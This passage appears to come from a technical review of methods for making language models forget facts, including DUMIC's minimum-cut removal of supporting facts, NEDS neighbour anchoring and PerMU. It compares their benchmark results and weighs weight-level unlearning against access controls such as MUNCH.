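MUNCH checks for questions that use a removed fact, but not for retained facts from which a user could deduce it. In the EDU-RELAT experiments, methods that trained only on the target removed the right supporting facts by accident, if at all. DUMIC, the method Wang and colleagues present in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, first finds those facts, then unlearns some of them with the target. It has three stages.

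The search stage starts from the target's subject and prompts the model for related facts. Each person or thing named in its replies becomes a new starting point, until a path reaches the target's object. A decoding method called the Jacobian lens adds names that appear in the model's middle layers but not in its reply. Adding these names raised the share of targets with at least one usable path from 76% to 93% on Gemma4-31B and from 91% to 96% on Qwen3.5-27B. The search took about 80 seconds per target.

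In the selection stage, another language model checks whether the facts on each path support the target. This check removed almost half of the candidate paths on Gemma. The method also drops a path if the model undergoing unlearning has too little confidence in any fact on it.

The last stage severs the remaining paths by unlearning at least one fact on each. To limit the damage, it chooses the set $C$ with the lowest total cost:

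$$C^* = \arg\min_{C}\sum_{t\in C}u(t) \quad\text{such that } C \text{ breaks every path},$$

where $u(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$. This is known as a minimum cut.

Suppose the target is the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be inferred through either their father Arthur or their mother Molly. The model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.80 that he is Ginny's, 0.90 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.85 that she is Ginny's. The cut with the lowest total confidence, 1.65, removes the two facts about Ginny. The model can then still name Ron's parents, but not Ginny's.

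Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books per model. The table compares unlearning the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact found, and the targets with the minimum cut. The path score measures how much the supporting paths weakened, up to a maximum of 1. "Neighbours" is the percentage of answers about other facts within three steps that stayed the same. The last two columns are scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU, the general knowledge test.

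| Model, method and facts removed | Path score | Neighbours | Reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, NPO with retain training: targets | 0.56 | 94.8 | 88.0 | 81.6 |
| … with all supporting facts | 0.95 | 61.3 | 88.2 | 82.0 |
| … with minimum cut | 0.88 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 81.6 |
| Gemma, NPO with retain training: targets | 0.39 | 92.6 | 77.8 | 76.2 |
| … with all supporting facts | 1.00 | 19.6 | 66.2 | 74.8 |
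| … with minimum cut | 0.58 | 84.4 | 74.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemma, gradient ascent: targets | 0.55 | 88.8 | 74.0 | 74.8 |
| … with all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.8 |
| … with minimum cut | 0.69 | 90.5 | 69.8 | 75.6 |

On Qwen with NPO, the minimum cut achieved most of the extra forgetting with much less damage. On Gemma, the cuts were less effective, and many paths remained. Gradient ascent on Gemma got a perfect score, but the model also failed every reasoning task and no longer gave any of its earlier answers about neighbouring facts, so the score isn't evidence of forgetting.

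The path score also favours DUMIC, because it measures whether the model still holds the supporting facts, which DUMIC trains it to lose. The tested paths come from a separate graph built from the books, so the test doesn't simply repeat the training data, but the two must overlap heavily. Nobody tested the unlearned models on multi-hop questions that depend on the targets.

The results got worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average path score over five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths for the added targets. Training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) also limited the method, with scores from −0.05 to 0.79.

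### Protecting the neighbours instead

NEDS, the training method that Dahal and colleagues introduced with the GONE benchmark, takes nearly the opposite approach. It uses a knowledge graph to find facts close to the target, but trains the model to keep them. For each removed fact, it collects candidates from the surrounding graph, picks the ten most similar in meaning as anchors, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{10} w_n\bigl[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\bigr].$$

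The first term lowers the probability of the removed answer $y$ to question $x$. The second is ordinary training on the anchors $(x_n, y_n)$, weighted by $w_n$, and $\lambda$ sets how much this second term counts. If the developer removes the fact that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, anchors drawn from nearby facts should keep the training from affecting all the other facts about him.

Dahal and colleagues trained only on direct questions, so their test is harder than one that repeats the training questions, though it covers the same facts. NEDS did far better than NPO on multi-hop questions with Llama, but had no advantage with Mistral-7B-Instruct. Higher is better in every column of the table.

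| Mistral model | Direct forgotten | Reversed forgotten | Multi-hop forgotten | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| NEDS | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

NPO matched NEDS on multi-hop questions and beat it on reversed ones. The original Mistral model scored only 0.58 on multi-hop questions, so there was less knowledge to remove. NEDS did better on retained facts, but that measure is hard to trust because every unlearned model in the table scored higher than the original. Unlearned models can't retain facts the original lacked, so the score must partly reflect how each model words its answers.

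A perfect multi-hop score also needs a control. The questions about retained facts are all direct, so a model that could no longer answer any multi-hop question would get 1.00 too. The benchmark's retained set also leaves out the facts most at risk, those close to the removed one, because Dahal and colleagues chose retained facts whose objects are more than three steps from it in the graph. They concede that NEDS favours forgetting over preserving neighbours when the removed fact and its neighbours are less well separated.

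The answers' probabilities suggest that NEDS removed less than its text scores imply. Dahal and colleagues measured how well probability separates removed answers from retained ones on Llama, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. NEDS scored 0.66 on direct questions and 0.72 on multi-hop ones. A score of 0.66 means that in about a third of random pairs, the model gives the removed answer a higher probability than the retained one. Some overlap is natural because some answers are longer or more unusual than others, but this much is hard to reconcile with complete erasure.

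NEDS also remained effective when Dahal and colleagues corrupted up to 80% of the anchors. This is reassuring for developers with a poor knowledge graph, but it also suggests that choosing the right neighbours matters less than the method's rationale implies.

### Lowering every form of the answer

A method that trains against the words "Elon Musk" may leave other ways of expressing the answer untouched. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang and colleagues try to make forgetting spread from the training question to the related questions in their benchmark, UGBench. Their method, PerMU, lowers the probability of all the tokens associated with the fact:

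1. Disturb the subject in the question, so that the model can no longer retrieve the fact properly.
2. Compare the model's scores for possible next tokens with its scores for the undisturbed question. Tokens that depend on the fact lose support.
3. Train the model to give those tokens lower probability when it sees the real question.

KLUE, the method from FaithUn, also tries to separate a fact from its answer, but it limits which neurons change, whereas PerMU changes what the model learns to predict.

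Its test questions differ in form from the training questions but concern the same facts, much as in GONE. They include single reasoning steps, so good results don't show that forgetting extends to longer chains of reasoning or to supporting facts. Wang and colleagues also found that stronger forgetting did more damage to the model's other abilities. It is less clear how the method behaves on different models, because an early version of the paper attributes one set of results to Llama-2 7B and the published version attributes it to Phi-1.3B.

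### What stronger forgetting costs

Qian and colleagues compared six unlearning methods by how much they make a model forget, how well they resist attempts to recover the answers, and how much reasoning ability they preserve. None did well on all three. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PALU had an overall forget quality of 93.0%, though its scores on the individual question forms were all lower. The most effective recovery method brought back only 12.9% of the lost answers, but the model kept 49.9% of its original score on BIG-Bench Hard. With RMU, the model kept 99.2% of its reasoning score but forgot little, and recovery methods brought back up to 76.3% of the multi-hop answers it had lost.

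Part of PALU's success probably comes from the damage it does to the model's reasoning. A model that loses half its ability to combine facts may lose roughly half its multi-hop answers even if it keeps every fact. The same damage could make the facts look harder to recover, since a model that reasons badly will give few right answers whatever the attacker tries.

Qian and colleagues tuned each method separately for each model and reported one setting. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a weaker version of PALU or a stronger version of RMU would have balanced forgetting and reasoning better. Plotting forgetting against reasoning at several strengths would show whether one method is better or the two were just applied at different strengths.

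General tests can miss damage to facts close to the target. When Wang and colleagues removed all the supporting facts from Qwen, between 26% and 39% of its answers about neighbouring facts changed, depending on the method, while its MMLU score stayed within about a point of the original. Even when they removed only the minimum cut, the share of neighbouring answers that changed was 6 to 14 percentage points higher than when they removed the targets alone.

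Dahal and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. Let $z_i$ be the model's representation of the target question and $z_j$ that of another question. If training moves the first by $\Delta z_i$, then under some smoothness assumptions

$$\lVert\Delta z_j\rVert \ge \lVert\Delta z_i\rVert - L\,\lVert z_j-z_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $L$ limits how quickly the effect of that change can vary from one question to another. If the target moves by 1 and $L\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert$ is 2, a question at distance 0.3 must move by at least 0.4. Beyond distance 0.5 the formula guarantees no movement at all. A representation can move without changing the answer, and facts that are close in a knowledge graph may not be close inside the model, so this explains a tendency rather than predicting which facts will go.

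Stopping early leaves more neighbouring answers unchanged. On Qwen, most of the forgetting happened in the first two or three passes through the data. With gradient ascent, the share of unchanged neighbouring answers fell from about 92% after the first pass to 74% after the fifth. A developer who tests only general knowledge would have no reason to stop sooner.

### How far forgetting should reach

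None of these methods determines how many steps away from a fact forgetting should extend. The number of facts to consider grows quickly with each step. If every person or thing in a graph had 20 links, there would be 20 facts one step away, 400 two steps away and 8,000 three steps away. That is why Choi and colleagues consider it risky to train away all multi-hop knowledge.

The argument for removing related facts widely is that removing only some of them may protect nobody. Someone who wants to know whether Ron and Ginny are siblings can work it out from a single remaining chain of facts. When the knowledge is dangerous, the supporting facts may also be so specialised that few other users would miss them, although the same biology can help make either a weapon or a vaccine.

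Narrow removal avoids taking away facts that nobody asked to remove. Suppose a woman asks a company to make its model forget who her brother is. The minimum cut might remove the names of his parents because the model is less confident of them than of her parents' names, even though he didn't ask for anything to be removed. Wide removal is also hard to verify, because a developer can check that a particular fact is gone but can't promise to have found everything that supports it. On Gemma, the search guided by the model found 1,376 usable paths, while a search of the reference graph found 2,794.

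It is easier to decide whether to remove common knowledge. If the target is the country where someone lives, the fact that Pretoria is in South Africa may help the model deduce it. Removing that fact would inconvenience every user and hardly slow down anyone determined to find the target, since they could look it up. DUMIC's costs don't reflect this, because they depend only on the model's confidence. A developer could instead assign a prohibitive cost to common knowledge and to facts about people who haven't asked for removal, and compute the cut from the remaining facts. If no acceptable cut exists, the target will remain deducible unless the developer restricts access to the model's answers.

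Controlling access avoids the damage that comes from changing the weights. MUNCH does this for questions and REDaCT for reasoning traces. A company can correct a mistaken refusal without retraining the model, and could let approved biologists ask questions that it blocks for everyone else. But checking each question separately is not enough. MUNCH would probably answer both "Who are Ron's parents?" and "Who are Ginny's parents?", since neither answer is on the list of removed facts, and the user could then infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings.

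Access control may also fall short of what a person asked for in a privacy request, because the company still holds the information in its model. As with REDaCT, anyone who can download the weights can run the model without the checks.
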